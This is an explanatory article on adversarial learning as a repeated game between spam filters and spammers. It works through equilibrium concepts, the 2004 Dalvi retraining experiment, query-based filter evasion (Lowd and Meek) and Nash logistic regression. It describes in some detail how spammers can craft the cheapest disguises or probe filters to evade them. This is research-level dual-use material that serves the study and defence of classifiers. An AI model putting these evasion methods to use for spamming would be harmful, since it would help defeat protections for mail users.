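# Adversarial learning as a repeated game: why a classifier and its attacker often fail to settle, and when they do settle

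## The players, their moves and the meanings of equilibrium

Adversarial learning is the part of machine learning that deals with systems facing an opponent. An ordinary classifier, a program that sorts inputs under labels such as "spam" and "legitimate", learns from past examples on the assumption that future inputs will look like them. Spammers, malware authors and fraudsters deliberately break that assumption by altering their inputs until the classifier mislabels them. Whoever runs the classifier then retrains it, fitting it again on data that include the altered inputs. The attackers alter their inputs again, and the exchange can go on for years. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi write in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* that in many security applications "the game seems never ending", which is why researchers often call it an "arms race".

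Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help determine whether the race between a classifier and its attacker has to go on. Its main tool is the equilibrium, roughly a pair of strategies that neither side has a reason to leave. Some contests have an equilibrium and reach it. In others an equilibrium exists but the usual retraining misses it, and in the rest no pair of fixed choices is stable. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each player can do, stands to gain and can see.

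### Moves, payoffs and costs

The classifier, or defender, chooses the rule that labels inputs. The attacker, or adversary, alters inputs so that the rule mislabels them, but faces either a penalty for the changes or a limit on them. *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019) separates attacks that tamper with the training data from attacks that probe a finished classifier for mistakes and exploit them. Retraining makes this distinction slightly less clear, because a message that evades the current filter may well end up in the next training set.

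Payoffs differ from model to model, but they tend to have the same parts. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) the attacker weighs the benefit of an attack against the cost of detection, and the defender weighs correct detections against false alarms. Other models, starting with a spam-filter experiment of 2004, also charge the attacker for each change to the input. A simple version looks like this:

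- attacker's payoff = L(d, a) − C(a)
- defender's payoff = −L(d, a) − F(d)

Here d is the defender's rule and a is the attacker's way of altering inputs. L is the harm from attacks that get through, C is what the alterations cost the attacker, and F is the harm from blocking legitimate inputs. If C and F are both zero, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

With costs in place, the payoffs no longer sum to zero, but in a single round this doesn't change either side's best choices. The attacker cannot influence F, so adding F to the attacker's payoff changes none of the attacker's choices, and the same is true of adding C to the defender's payoff. With both additions, the game is zero-sum again. A more serious departure from zero-sum occurs when the two sides value the harm itself differently. A spammer may earn a fraction of a cent from a message that wastes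 several minutes of its recipient's time. Dasgupta and Collins report a similar objection from Brückner and colleagues, that the zero-sum assumption is too pessimistic because the learner's loss need not equal the adversary's gain.

### A filter with two cues

In a small example, a spam filter can check for one of two cues, A or B, and a spammer can hide only one of them. The filter catches nothing if the spammer has hidden the cue it checks for. Otherwise, it catches 0.9 of the spam when it checks for A and 0.6 when it checks for B. The defender wants a high catch rate and the spammer wants a low one, so the game is zero-sum.

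A best response is the strategy that does best against the other player's current strategy. The players might take turns, each playing a best response to the other.

| Step | Who has just moved | Cue watched | Cue hidden | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defender | A | B | 0.9 |
| 2 | Spammer | A | A | 0 |
| 3 | Defender | B | A | 0.6 |
| 4 | Spammer | B | B | 0 |

After step 4 the defender goes back to watching A, as in step 1, though neither player has made a mistake. The four rows cover every combination of moves in the game, and in each of them one player would rather switch.

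A pure strategy is one fixed choice, such as "watch A". A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, and the table shows that this game has none in pure strategies. A mixed strategy picks among the choices at random with set probabilities. Suppose the defender watches A with probability p. The filter then catches 0.6(1 − p) on average if the spammer hides A, and 0.9p if the spammer hides B. These are equal at p = 0.4, where both are 0.36. Suppose also that the spammer hides A with probability q. Watching A then catches 0.9(1 − q) and watching B catches 0.6q, and these are equal at q = 0.6, where both are again 0.36. So in the mixed equilibrium the defender watches A with probability 0.4 and the spammer hides A with probability 0.6. The defender watches the weaker cue more often because the spammer usually hides the stronger one.

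The 0.36 is the minimax value of the game. With its best mixed strategy, the defender can guarantee an average catch rate of at least 0.36, and the spammer can hold it to at most 0.36, whatever the other does. Without randomising, the defender can guarantee only 0, and the spammer can only hold the catch rate to at most 0.6, by always hiding A.

Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, possibly mixed. His proof maps each combination of strategies to the set of best responses against it, then uses a theorem of Kakutani's to show that some combination is among the best responses to itself. The proof doesn't show how to reach that combination. At the equilibrium of the cue game, both cues catch 0.36, so the data give the defender no reason to choose a 40:60 split over any other. If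 the spammer hides A slightly more often than 0.6, the best filter is "watch B". A retraining procedure that returns the single best filter each time will never return the mix.

The game does have a pure equilibrium if the filter is given a third cue, C, that the spammer cannot hide and that catches 0.7 of the spam. If the filter watches C while the spammer hides A, the defender cannot do better by switching (B would catch 0.6), and the spammer cannot lower the rate. Alternating best responses reach this equilibrium from any starting point, provided that the spammer does not switch when there is nothing to gain. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend putting weight on features that an attacker cannot change without spoiling the attack.

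### What each player knows

"Full information" can mean that a player knows the other's current strategy, the other's payoffs, or the rule by which the other updates. Models of adversarial learning often assume that a player has one of these kinds of knowledge but not another. A spammer with a copy of the filter can see which cue it uses today without knowing how much the defender minds false alarms. A spammer who knows only that the defender refits the filter every Monday on last week's mail cannot see the current filter, but may be able to predict the next one.

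Seeing the other's strategy matters most when one side moves first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy, the follower sees it and gives a best response, and the leader has chosen the commitment with that response in mind. This assumes that the leader cannot reverse the commitment and can predict the follower's response, which usually requires knowing the follower's payoffs. Dasgupta and Collins make the defender the leader, since the defender typically publishes a classifier before the attacker acts. Zhou and colleagues also review models in which the attacker leads and the classifier adapts. In the cue game, a defender who commits to one cue catches nothing. A defender who commits to the 0.4 mix catches 0.36 even if the spammer knows the exact probabilities, so long as the spammer cannot see which cue was drawn. That condition can fail in practice, because spammers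 can send test messages to a live filter and would have a month to find the cue if it were drawn monthly.

Periodic retraining only partly fits a Stackelberg game. The defender leads between retrainings, but each retraining revises a commitment that would be final in that game.

When players don't know each other's payoffs, the game needs a different equilibrium concept. In a Bayesian game, each player has a type, such as "can disguise a message easily" or "can disguise a message only with difficulty". Each player knows its own type but only the probabilities of the other's. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player has a strategy that is a best response on average over the types it may be facing. This assumes that the players agree on those probabilities, which is a strong assumption for a mail provider and a spammer who have never met. Repeating the game adds a complication,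 because an attacker who acts on private knowledge may reveal it.

A player who knows the other's update rule can benefit from it even without seeing the other's current strategy. Suppose the defender always retrains to the best response against the cue hidden in the previous round, while the spammer picks a cue at the same moment. If the spammer hid A last time, the filter will now watch B, so the spammer hides B. Next round the filter will watch A, so the spammer hides A. The filter never catches any spam, though each retraining was correct for the data it used. The 0.4 mix can't be predicted this way because its probabilities don't depend on past rounds.

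In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) start from the observation that two players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the other has chosen. Neither has to know the other's payoffs. The alternating cycle never meets this condition, because only the player who has just moved is responding to its opponent's current choice, while the opponent is still responding to an old one.

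The probabilities in a mixed strategy can be read as one player's uncertainty about what the other will do, with each player taking a definite action rather than randomising. In a two-player game, if both players know the two payoff functions, know that the other is rational, and know what the other expects, then their expectations form a Nash equilibrium. The 0.6 in the cue game is then the defender's belief about the spammer, who needn't randomise at all. But knowing the other's expectations is a demanding condition, and a filter operator and a spammer have few ways to meet it other than long experience of each other.

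### Correlated play

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, called the assumption that players know each other's strategies "rather restrictive" and showed how rational players behave without it. Suppose a mediator draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player, after hearing its recommendation, expects to gain by doing something else. Aumann proved that rational players will produce such a distribution even without a mediator if their rationality is common knowledge and they share a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because their information differs.

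Correlating their moves can help both players when their interests are only partly opposed. Aumann's example is the game of chicken, in which each driver can yield or go straight. Both get 6 if both yield and 0 if neither does. Otherwise, the one who goes straight gets 7 and the other gets 2. The mixed Nash equilibrium gives each driver an average of 4⅔. Suppose instead that a mediator picks one of the three crash-free outcomes with equal probability and tells each driver only their own move. Each driver then gets 5 on average if both obey. A driver told to yield prefers to obey, because yielding gives 4 on average and going straight gives 3.5.

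Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium. It requires only that no player can gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing any recommendation. *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games* (2019) credits the idea to Moulin and Vial in 1978. The two concepts differ only in when a player considers deviating. As *Correlated optimin* (2026) explains, correlated equilibrium tests deviations after the player sees the recommendation, and the coarse version tests them before. The coarse version therefore assumes that a player who has agreed to listen will also obey. Spammers and filters have no mediator to give them recommendations, but the concept matters here because the average play of no-regret learning rules tends towards coarse correlated equilibria.

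In a two-player zero-sum game, this extra freedom does not change the equilibrium payoffs. Some fixed cue achieves a catch rate of at least 0.36 against any average behaviour by the spammer, and some fixed disguise holds the rate to 0.36 or less against any average behaviour by the defender. Every coarse correlated equilibrium of the cue game must therefore have a catch rate of exactly 0.36.

The four-step cycle fails even this weak test, because each player would have done better by never responding to the other. The catch rate over the cycle averages (0.9 + 0 + 0.6 + 0)/4 = 0.375. Against the spammer's same four moves, a defender who stuck to A would have caught 0.45. Against the defender's same four moves, a spammer who stuck to hiding A would have held the rate to 0.30.

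### A run of single rounds and a repeated game

Alternating best responses are strictly a series of single rounds, though they look like a repeated game and people often call them one. Each player makes the best move against the other's latest move and ignores what will follow. Retraining usually works this way, using data from past rounds without accounting for how the attacker will respond to the new filter.

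In a repeated game in the strict sense, players face the same stage game (a single round) again and again, and they care about the whole stream of payoffs. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the standard version, in which a strategy assigns an action, possibly a random one, to every history a player might have seen. A strategy can therefore include promises and threats, such as "I will hold back as long as you do". Each round of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, and a patient player has a δ close to 1.

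Such plans don't open up new outcomes for filters and spammers in a zero-sum game with full information. The defender can ignore history and choose between the two cues afresh each round with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The expected catch rate is then at least 0.36 in every round, whatever the spammer has learned from earlier ones. The spammer can likewise hold it to 0.36 by ignoring history and randomizing each round. If both discount the future at the same rate, the repeated game is also zero-sum, and since neither side will accept less than it can guarantee, every equilibrium gives an expected catch rate averaging 0.36 per round. Nash had already noted that any two equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game give the players the same payoffs. Threats don't change the result, because any reward to the spammer lowers the defender's catch rate and the two sides have nothing to bargain over.

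The folk theorem is the general result for players whose interests are only partly opposed. For payoffs averaged over many rounds, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational, as *Regularity of the minmax value and equilibria in multiplayer Blackwell games* (2022) summarises it. Payoffs are feasible if some distribution over the players' actions produces them on average. They are individually rational if each player gets at least its minmax payoff, the lowest level to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In a zero-sum game, only the value of the game meets both conditions, but in other games the set of payoffs that do can be a large region. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, presents a narrower version that Friedman proved in 1971, in which patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that both prefer to some equilibrium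 of the stage game, because each can threaten to return to that equilibrium permanently.

Wolitzky's example of two players who each choose between effort and shirking transfers quite easily to spam. Effort here means restraint, with the spammer keeping the volume down and the defender keeping the filter loose enough to spare legitimate mail. If both hold back, each gets 2. If only one does, that player gets −1 and the other gets 3. If neither does, both get 0, and this is the only equilibrium of a single round. If the game is repeated and each player sees what the other did, both can threaten to abandon restraint forever after the first breach. A player who breaches then gets 3 once and 0 afterwards, instead of 2 in every round, so neither gains by breaching when the discount factor δ is at least 1/3.

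Noise limits this cooperation. In Wolitzky's version the players see only a good or a bad public signal. The good signal appears with probability p if both hold back and with the lower probability q if one of them doesn't, so players are sometimes punished even when both held back. If both players must act alike after every history, each can get at most 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q), which is about 1.67 when p = 0.9 and q = 0.6. More patience does not raise this limit. A separate signal about each player removes it, because the players can then tell who failed to hold back.

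For spam I would expect... the folk theorem to matter less than its generality suggests.

A mail provider faces many spammers and cannot tell them apart, so it cannot reward or punish them individually. A spammer who holds back mostly benefits the other spammers.

### Four meanings of settling

A contest can settle in any of four senses, and the cue game can settle in one without settling in the others.

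In the strictest sense, settling means that the strategies stop changing. The defender keeps the same filter, the spammer keeps the same disguise, and neither has a reason to change. This happens once the filter has cue C, which the spammer can't hide, but never in the four-step cycle. Learning theorists call this last-iterate convergence, where the last iterate is the strategy a player is using now.

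In a weaker sense, play settles when the averages stop changing. Over many rounds of the cycle, the defender watches A half the time and the spammer hides A half the time, and these shares hold steady while the players keep switching. But they differ from the equilibrium shares of 0.4 and 0.6. If each player responds to the other's whole record instead of the latest move, a rule called fictitious play, the long-run shares in a zero-sum game approach equilibrium, even though each player still makes a definite choice in every round. This is of limited use to a defender, because only the latest filter will screen tomorrow's mail. To benefit from the average, the defender would have to keep the old filters and choose among them at random.

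Payoffs can also settle while the strategies keep changing. The spammer who predicts each retraining holds the catch rate at 0 forever, even though both players switch cues every round. Someone who looked only at the catch rate might conclude that the contest was over.

Lastly, settling may mean that no new moves appear. The four-step cycle is settled in this sense from the start, because it only ever uses two filters and two disguises, all of which a defender sees in one full turn. Strategies can also stop changing while new moves are still possible. The equilibrium with cue C lasts until a spammer finds a way to hide C, and when that will happen can't be predicted from within the old game.

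## A spam filter that retrains against added words

An experiment on real email closely resembles the four-step cycle of the cue game. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described spammers and filter builders as playing a "never-ending game". People were rebuilding beaten filters by hand, and the paper was an attempt to automate part of that work. Existing methods for data that drift over time were not enough, because they did not allow for data changing in response to the classifier.

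The spammer turns each spam message x into A(x), which may be x itself, and leaves legitimate mail alone. The filter C then labels what arrives. If y is the true class of a message, the two utilities are:

- defender's utility = average of U_C(C(A(x)), y) − cost of measuring the features used
- spammer's utility = average of U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))

W is the total cost of the changes. Measuring costs matter in fields such as counter-terrorism, where one feature may take staff and equipment to observe, but for email they are negligible. The experiments used these values:

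| | Spam blocked | Spam delivered | Legitimate mail blocked | Legitimate mail delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Defender | 1 | −1 | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 1 |

### The cheapest disguise

The filter is naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time, which treats the words in a message as independent pieces of evidence. Each word contributes its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in spam to its probability in legitimate mail. The filter adds these to the overall log-odds of spam and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for blocking legitimate mail is 10, the filter blocks a message only when the odds of spam are better than 5.5 to 1, and a penalty of 1,000 raises this to 500.5 to 1.

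Dalvi and colleagues assume that the spammer knows all of this, including the probabilities that the filter has learned. Call the amount by which a message exceeds the threshold its gap. The spammer has to close the gap as cheaply as possible, which is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Let δ(i, v) be 1 if the spammer changes feature i to value v, and 0 if not. Let w(i, v) be the cost of that change and g(i, v) the resulting fall in log-odds. The spammer then solves:

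- minimise the sum of w(i, v) · δ(i, v)
- subject to: the sum of g(i, v) · δ(i, v) is at least the gap, and each feature takes at most one new value

The spammer uses the solution only if it costs less than the 20 that a delivered message brings in. Suppose a message has a gap of 5, and adding "syntax", "phonology" or "workshop" lowers the log-odds by 2.5, 2 and 1.5. The spammer needs all three words, because no two of them close the gap. At 1 per word, the spammer pays 3 and gains 20.

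When every added word carries the same penalty, the spammer can add the most helpful words first. When the penalties differ, choosing the words is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This is because the choice includes the knapsack problem of filling a bag under a weight limit. Rounding the log-odds to whole steps makes the problem manageable.

### The filter's reply

The defender knows how the spammer chooses a disguise, and so can ask of any message x′ which original messages the spammer would have turned into it. The probability of seeing x′ as spam becomes

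P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over all x with A(x) = x′

The rest of the naive Bayes calculation stays the same, because the spammer doesn't alter legitimate mail. In the example, a sales pitch that contains "syntax", "phonology" and "workshop" looks fairly innocent. But the new formula also counts the probability of a possible original, the same pitch without those three words, which is much more typical of spam.

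A message may have a huge number of possible originals. Dalvi and colleagues narrowed the search by proving that if x′ is the cheapest disguise for x, it is also the cheapest disguise for every message part of the way from x to x′. The filter can therefore use the messages one change away from x′ to decide which larger changes to consider. Adding up the probabilities of those messages alone gives a lower bound on the sum over all possible originals, and in the experiments this bound worked well enough by itself.

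The formula also makes the new filter deliver some messages that plain naive Bayes would block. Suppose a spammer could have disguised such a message within budget. Under the assumed strategy, the spammer would never send it as it stands, so its probability as spam is zero and the filter delivers it. This helps legitimate mail, because a few innocent messages that used to look like spam now get through.

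### One round on Ling-Spam

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. It is small and rather specialised (words common among linguists are unusually good evidence of legitimate mail). Researchers still use it, and *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) includes it alongside three much larger collections, one with 75,419 emails.

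The spammer had three kinds of disguise. In the first, each added word cost 1, so the budget allowed 20 words. In the second, the cost depended on length, at 0.1 per character. In the third, the spammer replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 each. With the penalty for blocking legitimate mail at 10, the filters missed this many of the 481 spam messages:

| Spammer's disguise | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the attacker-aware filter |
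|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, charged by length | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Twenty added words were enough to get every spam message past naive Bayes. The attacker-aware filter reduced misses to about their level before the attack. Naive Bayes blocked two legitimate messages in each test, while the attacker-aware filter blocked one in the synonym test and none in the others.

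Those few false alarms matter a lot when the penalty for them is high. With a penalty of 1,000, naive Bayes on untouched mail misses 165 spam messages and blocks one legitimate message, for an average utility of about 0.54. The aware filter, facing added words, misses 164 spam messages and blocks no legitimate mail, for an average of about 0.89, and nearly all of the difference comes from the one legitimate message that naive Bayes blocked.

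The results were similar on a second collection with a higher share of spam, where the attack pushed the utility of naive Bayes below zero.

However, these figures come from testing the aware filter against the attack it was designed to counter. The table's "not reported" cell is more worrying. With a penalty of 10, naive Bayes catches 387 of the untouched spam messages (481 minus 94), and the added-words result shows that the spammer could have disguised all of them within budget. By the formula, the aware filter therefore delivers all 387 if the spammer sends them unaltered. The spammer's best reply to the aware filter is to stop disguising spam, which uses none of the budget, and the best reply to undisguised spam is the original naive Bayes filter. This produces the same cycle as in the cue game, with two filters and two ways of sending spam.

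### The repeated experiment

The simulated spammer in the repeated experiment didn't discover this, because it never worked out a reply to the aware filter itself. It replied to a naive Bayes imitation. Each round went as follows:

1. The spammer fits a naive Bayes model to the labels that the filter gave in the previous round.
2. The spammer finds the cheapest disguises against that model and applies them to the original spam, not to the versions sent in the last round.
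3. The defender labels the new mail with an attacker-aware filter built on the same naive Bayes model.
4. A new naive Bayes model, fitted to the new mail and the labels it has just received, becomes the starting point for the next round.

Dalvi and colleagues ran this game on Ling-Spam with added words, for about 14 rounds at each of the three penalties. The aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the players never reached an equilibrium, and utility alternated between two values.

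The filter and the spammer cycle because the value of the "good" words, those that count most strongly towards a message being legitimate, keeps changing. In one round the spammer adds the best of these words to the spam. The next naive Bayes model is fitted to mail in which they appear in both spam and legitimate messages, so they stop being good evidence of either. The spammer then switches to other words. The first group now appears only in legitimate mail again, so the following model restores their old value. The spammer returns to them, and the cycle repeats every two rounds.

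A cycle like this requires each new model to be trained only on the latest round, so that it retains nothing about the first group of words, which spammers were using two rounds ago. (Filters that keep all past attacks in their training data come up later.) *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes the scheme as "forward myopic". The term fits both players, because the spammer could have foreseen that the defender would learn the new words, and the defender could have foreseen that the old ones would return.

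### How much the oscillation proves

An alternating utility curve could be noise. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026), which trains an eavesdropper and a detector in turn, checks for this in two ways. It measures the correlation between each round and the next, which is strongly negative if play really alternates and near zero if it only fluctuates at random. It also retrains one player several times against an unchanged opponent to see how much the result varies. The 2004 paper reports neither figure, but noise is unlikely there. Fitting naive Bayes only involves counting, so the same data give the same model, and the behaviour of the good words explains why the curve repeats every two rounds.

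It is less clear how far the cycle applies to real spammers. The simulation lets the spammer imitate the filter with naive Bayes on the grounds that the imitation performed about as well as the real filter. But two filters with similar average performance can disagree about particular messages, and a spammer would look for those messages. Some of them may well be undisguised spam, which the simulated spammer sends only if the imitation lets it through.

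Another weakness is that after the first round, the models learn from the filter's own decisions instead of the true classes, so any spam the filter misses is treated as legitimate mail when the next model is trained. A real provider could use complaints from users to correct some of these mistakes. Also, only the simplest disguise, adding words at a fixed cost, was tested over repeated rounds. Replacing words with synonyms might give different results, since each word has only a few and the spammer could run out.

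Later researchers have treated such cycles as a correctable fault in the procedure. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), which models a scammer and an automated system that wastes the scammer's time, calls oscillation "a known failure mode" of repeated best responses. It damps each update so that strategies move only part of the way towards the new best response. If play still alternates between two pairs of strategies, the program averages them and stops. The averaged strategies may not be an equilibrium, and they aren't one in the cue game.

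The cycle also depends on the type of filter. Naive Bayes adds up evidence over the whole message, so enough good words can outweigh any number of bad ones. In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) split each message into parts and blocked it if any part looked like spam. Good words in one part then couldn't offset a sales pitch in another, and the filter held up better against added words than ordinary filters. The simplest version splits the message in half, and they acknowledge that a spammer could evade this by changing where the words go.

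### Does the game have an equilibrium?

The repeated experiment never reached an equilibrium, but one may still exist. Dalvi and colleagues state one positive result, Theorem 2.1, for a binary cost model in which the spammer either can turn a given message into another at a cost of 1 or cannot do so at all. Such a game always has a Nash equilibrium, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. The paper omits the proof for lack of space.

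Theorem 2.1 does not cover the experiment, where the penalty for adding three words is three times the penalty for adding one. It would cover a fixed penalty for adding any number of words up to 20. But the single-round word-adding game has finitely many messages, disguises and filters, so Nash's 1950 theorem guarantees an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. Theorem 2.1 mainly contributes a faster way to calculate it, and even that is less useful than it sounds, because the number of possible messages doubles with every word in the vocabulary.

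Dalvi and colleagues thought equilibria were impractical for the general game. With ten words there are 1,024 possible messages, and a filter can label each one spam or legitimate, so there are 2^1,024 possible filters, a number with 309 digits. The best general algorithms they knew of for finding an equilibrium could take time exponential in the number of strategies. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute, but still too hard for a game this large. The players would also need to know the exact probability of every message, and each would have to count on the other to play optimally, which Dalvi and colleagues called "highly unrealistic". Standard game theory "gives no guidance on how to play" against an opponent who doesn't play optimally.

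The objection about computing time does not apply to every version of the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* shows that the defender needs only threshold rules, which flag every attack worth more than some amount to the attacker. If there are n possible attacks, this cuts the number of filters to consider from 2^n to n + 1, and every equilibrium can be computed efficiently. In most cases of interest, the defender has to randomise among thresholds. However, the paper states that its model doesn't fit spam, because the model lets the attacker collect the reward even when the defender detects the attack, while a blocked spam message earns nothing.

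Dalvi and colleagues left open the most general conditions under which these games have Nash or correlated equilibria, what form the equilibria take, and when repeated play converges to them. They also asked how far analysis could follow the chain in which the spammer anticipates the aware filter, the defender anticipates that spammer, and so on indefinitely. Other open problems were games with several spammers at once and spammers who play badly.

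### When neither side knows the other

The most criticized assumption was that each player knows everything about the other. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) dropped this assumption for the defender in *Adversarial classification*. Their filter assigns a probability to each disguise the spammer might use instead of predicting a single one. They tested it on 4,601 emails with a spammer who could add at most one word, and compared it with a filter designed as if the spammer's beliefs about being caught were known. The two did about equally well when the assumed beliefs were nearly right. As the spammer's real beliefs moved away from them, the second filter lost accuracy, while the first stayed above 87%. However, a defender who overestimated the uncertainty did worse against a predictable spammer.

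*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) drops the assumption that the spammer can see the filter. The spammer can only send test messages and observe which ones are blocked. He starts with one message that is blocked and one that gets through, and he knows which features the filter might use and how much each change to a message would weaken the sales pitch. His aim is to find a message that gets through and stays as close as possible to the ideal pitch.

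This takes much less knowledge than a copy of the filter. For a linear filter, which adds up weighted features as naive Bayes does, the attacker needs to learn roughly which changes lower the score most relative to how undesirable those changes are to the attacker. If features can take any numerical value, changing the single best one is enough. The problem is harder when features are either present or absent, and finding out whether a particular word ever matters can be NP-complete. Even so, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker who considers all changes equally undesirable can evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

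In their tests, the filters were trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages, and the attacker usually did better than the guarantee. More than half of the successful runs ended within 17% of the lowest cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. The median run against naive Bayes took about 261,000 queries when the attacker chose words from a full dictionary, and 25,000 when the attacker used a list of 1,000 common words. Some runs, including 16.3% of those against naive Bayes, failed at the start because the attacker never found a word that changed the filter's decision. Vorobeychik and Li later generalised the theory in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, showing that a classifier that can be learned efficiently can also be reverse engineered efficiently. Keeping a filter secret therefore probably delays attackers more than it provides lasting protection.

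How much time is enough depends on how often the defender retrains. Lowd and Meek tested this on a small scale in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005. Adding lists of good words found by querying reduced the amount of blocked spam by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by over 99% for a maximum entropy filter, another linear type. They then retrained both filters on the original data plus 5,000 recent messages, in which the spam was disguised, and gave the recent messages extra weight. Against the same attacks, the retrained filters blocked about as much spam as the original filters had before any attack.

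Lowd and Meek write that good words "soon cease to be good" when spammers overuse them, which is the first half of the 2004 cycle. Their test ends before the spammer looks for new words. They kept the original 500,000 messages in the data when they retrained, so their filters retained more past data than those in the repeated experiment, but they didn't test whether old words would regain their value. They are confident in retraining because they assume "(and hope!)" that a defender can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. In their other 2005 paper, they ask whether the knowledge that defeats a filter today will be useful tomorrow. In the 2004 simulation, a list of good words was useless in the next round but worked again in the one after.

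## Spam filters trained at a Nash equilibrium

The filter and the spammer in the 2004 experiment alternated because each responded fully to the other's latest known move. A defender could skip this exchange by computing a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to leave, and releasing the filter from that pair. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) shows when such a pair exists in pure strategies, when it is unique, and how to find it. In the paper's game, both sides choose at the same time, and each knows the other's objective and possible moves but not the other's choice.

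Simultaneous choice suits some kinds of filtering better than others. Brückner's doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games* (2012), gives the example of a provider that screens its customers' outgoing mail. A spammer with an account there has to guess what the filter will block, because the provider will probably close the account after a wrong guess. The provider also has little time to correct its own mistakes, since other providers may block its server. A Stackelberg game, covered in the next section, better fits a filter that spammers can study after its release.

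### Two costs that only partly conflict

The attacker in this model stands for everyone who sends mail, including legitimate senders. Each email is a list of numbers x, and the filter has a list of weights w. It blocks the email if the weighted sum w·x, the email's score, is positive. The attacker replaces each training email x_i with an altered version x_i′. The label y_i is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and the attacker cannot change it. The general costs are:

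- defender's cost = sum of c_d,i · ℓ_d(w·x_i′, y_i) + ρ_d · Ω_d(w)
- attacker's cost = sum of c_a,i · ℓ_a(w·x_i′, y_i) + ρ_a · Ω_a(x, x′)

Here ℓ is a player's loss on one email, and c is how much that email matters to the player. Ω_d is a regulariser, a penalty that discourages the filter from relying on very large weights, and Ω_a is the attacker's penalty for changing the mail. The parameters ρ_d and ρ_a set how heavily the two penalties count. In the version called Nash logistic regression, with every email weighted equally, the costs become:

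- defender's cost = average of log(1 + exp(−y_i w·x_i′)) + (ρ_d/2) · |w|²
- attacker's cost = average of log(1 + exp(w·x_i′)) + (ρ_a/2) · average of |x_i′ − x_i|²

If the attacker changes nothing, the defender's problem is ordinary logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear filter.

Suppose a spam message has a score of 2, so the filter blocks it. The defender's loss is 0.13 and the attacker's is 2.13. If a legitimate message has the same score, both losses are 2.13, because neither the provider nor the sender wants it blocked. Brückner and colleagues point out that a fraudster who wants to make money from stolen account details isn't trying to cause false alarms, whereas a zero-sum model would have the attacker gain from them.

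A little calculus gives the attacker's best reply to a filter, provided that the altered email stays within the allowed range:

x_i′ = x_i − (p_i/ρ_a) · w

where p_i is the probability of spam that the filter assigns to the altered email. The attacker moves each email directly away from whatever the filter counts as a sign of spam, and moves it further if the filter is more suspicious. Legitimate mail hardly moves because its p_i is close to zero, although the model allows its senders to change it. The experiments show the same pattern. On one provider's mail, the equilibrium attacker added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and removed 31.2, but added only 0.7 to each legitimate message and removed 1.0.

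### When there is exactly one equilibrium

The cue game had no pure equilibrium because the spammer had to hide one cue completely and leave the other in full view. In this game, emails and weights can change by any small amount, and each player's best reply shifts gradually as the other player moves. At least one pure equilibrium exists under these conditions:

- Both losses are convex, meaning that their slope never decreases as the score rises, and they have continuous second derivatives.
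- Both penalties are strongly convex, so their curvature never falls below some positive minimum.
- Each player's set of moves is closed and bounded, and includes every point on a line between two allowed moves.

For the equilibrium to be unique, the two losses must also have the same curvature at every score. The two logistic losses do, since the second derivative of each is p(1 − p). Brückner and colleagues call this a crucial restriction, because players whose costs differ arbitrarily may have several equilibria. There must also be enough regularisation between the two players:

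ρ_d · ρ_a > τ² · (c_d · c_a)/(λ_d · λ_a)

The term c_d · c_a multiplies the two players' weights for each email and adds up the results. λ_d and λ_a are the smallest curvatures of the two penalties. τ is half the largest absolute value that the sum of the two losses' slopes can take. In Nash logistic regression with n equally weighted emails, c_d · c_a is 1/n, λ_d is 1, λ_a is 1/n and τ is less than 1. The right-hand side is therefore below 1, and it is enough that

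ρ_d ≥ 1/ρ_a

The last condition is that either both players give each email the same weight, or the penalty for altering one email doesn't depend on what happens to the others. Nash logistic regression meets this condition because its penalty treats each email separately.

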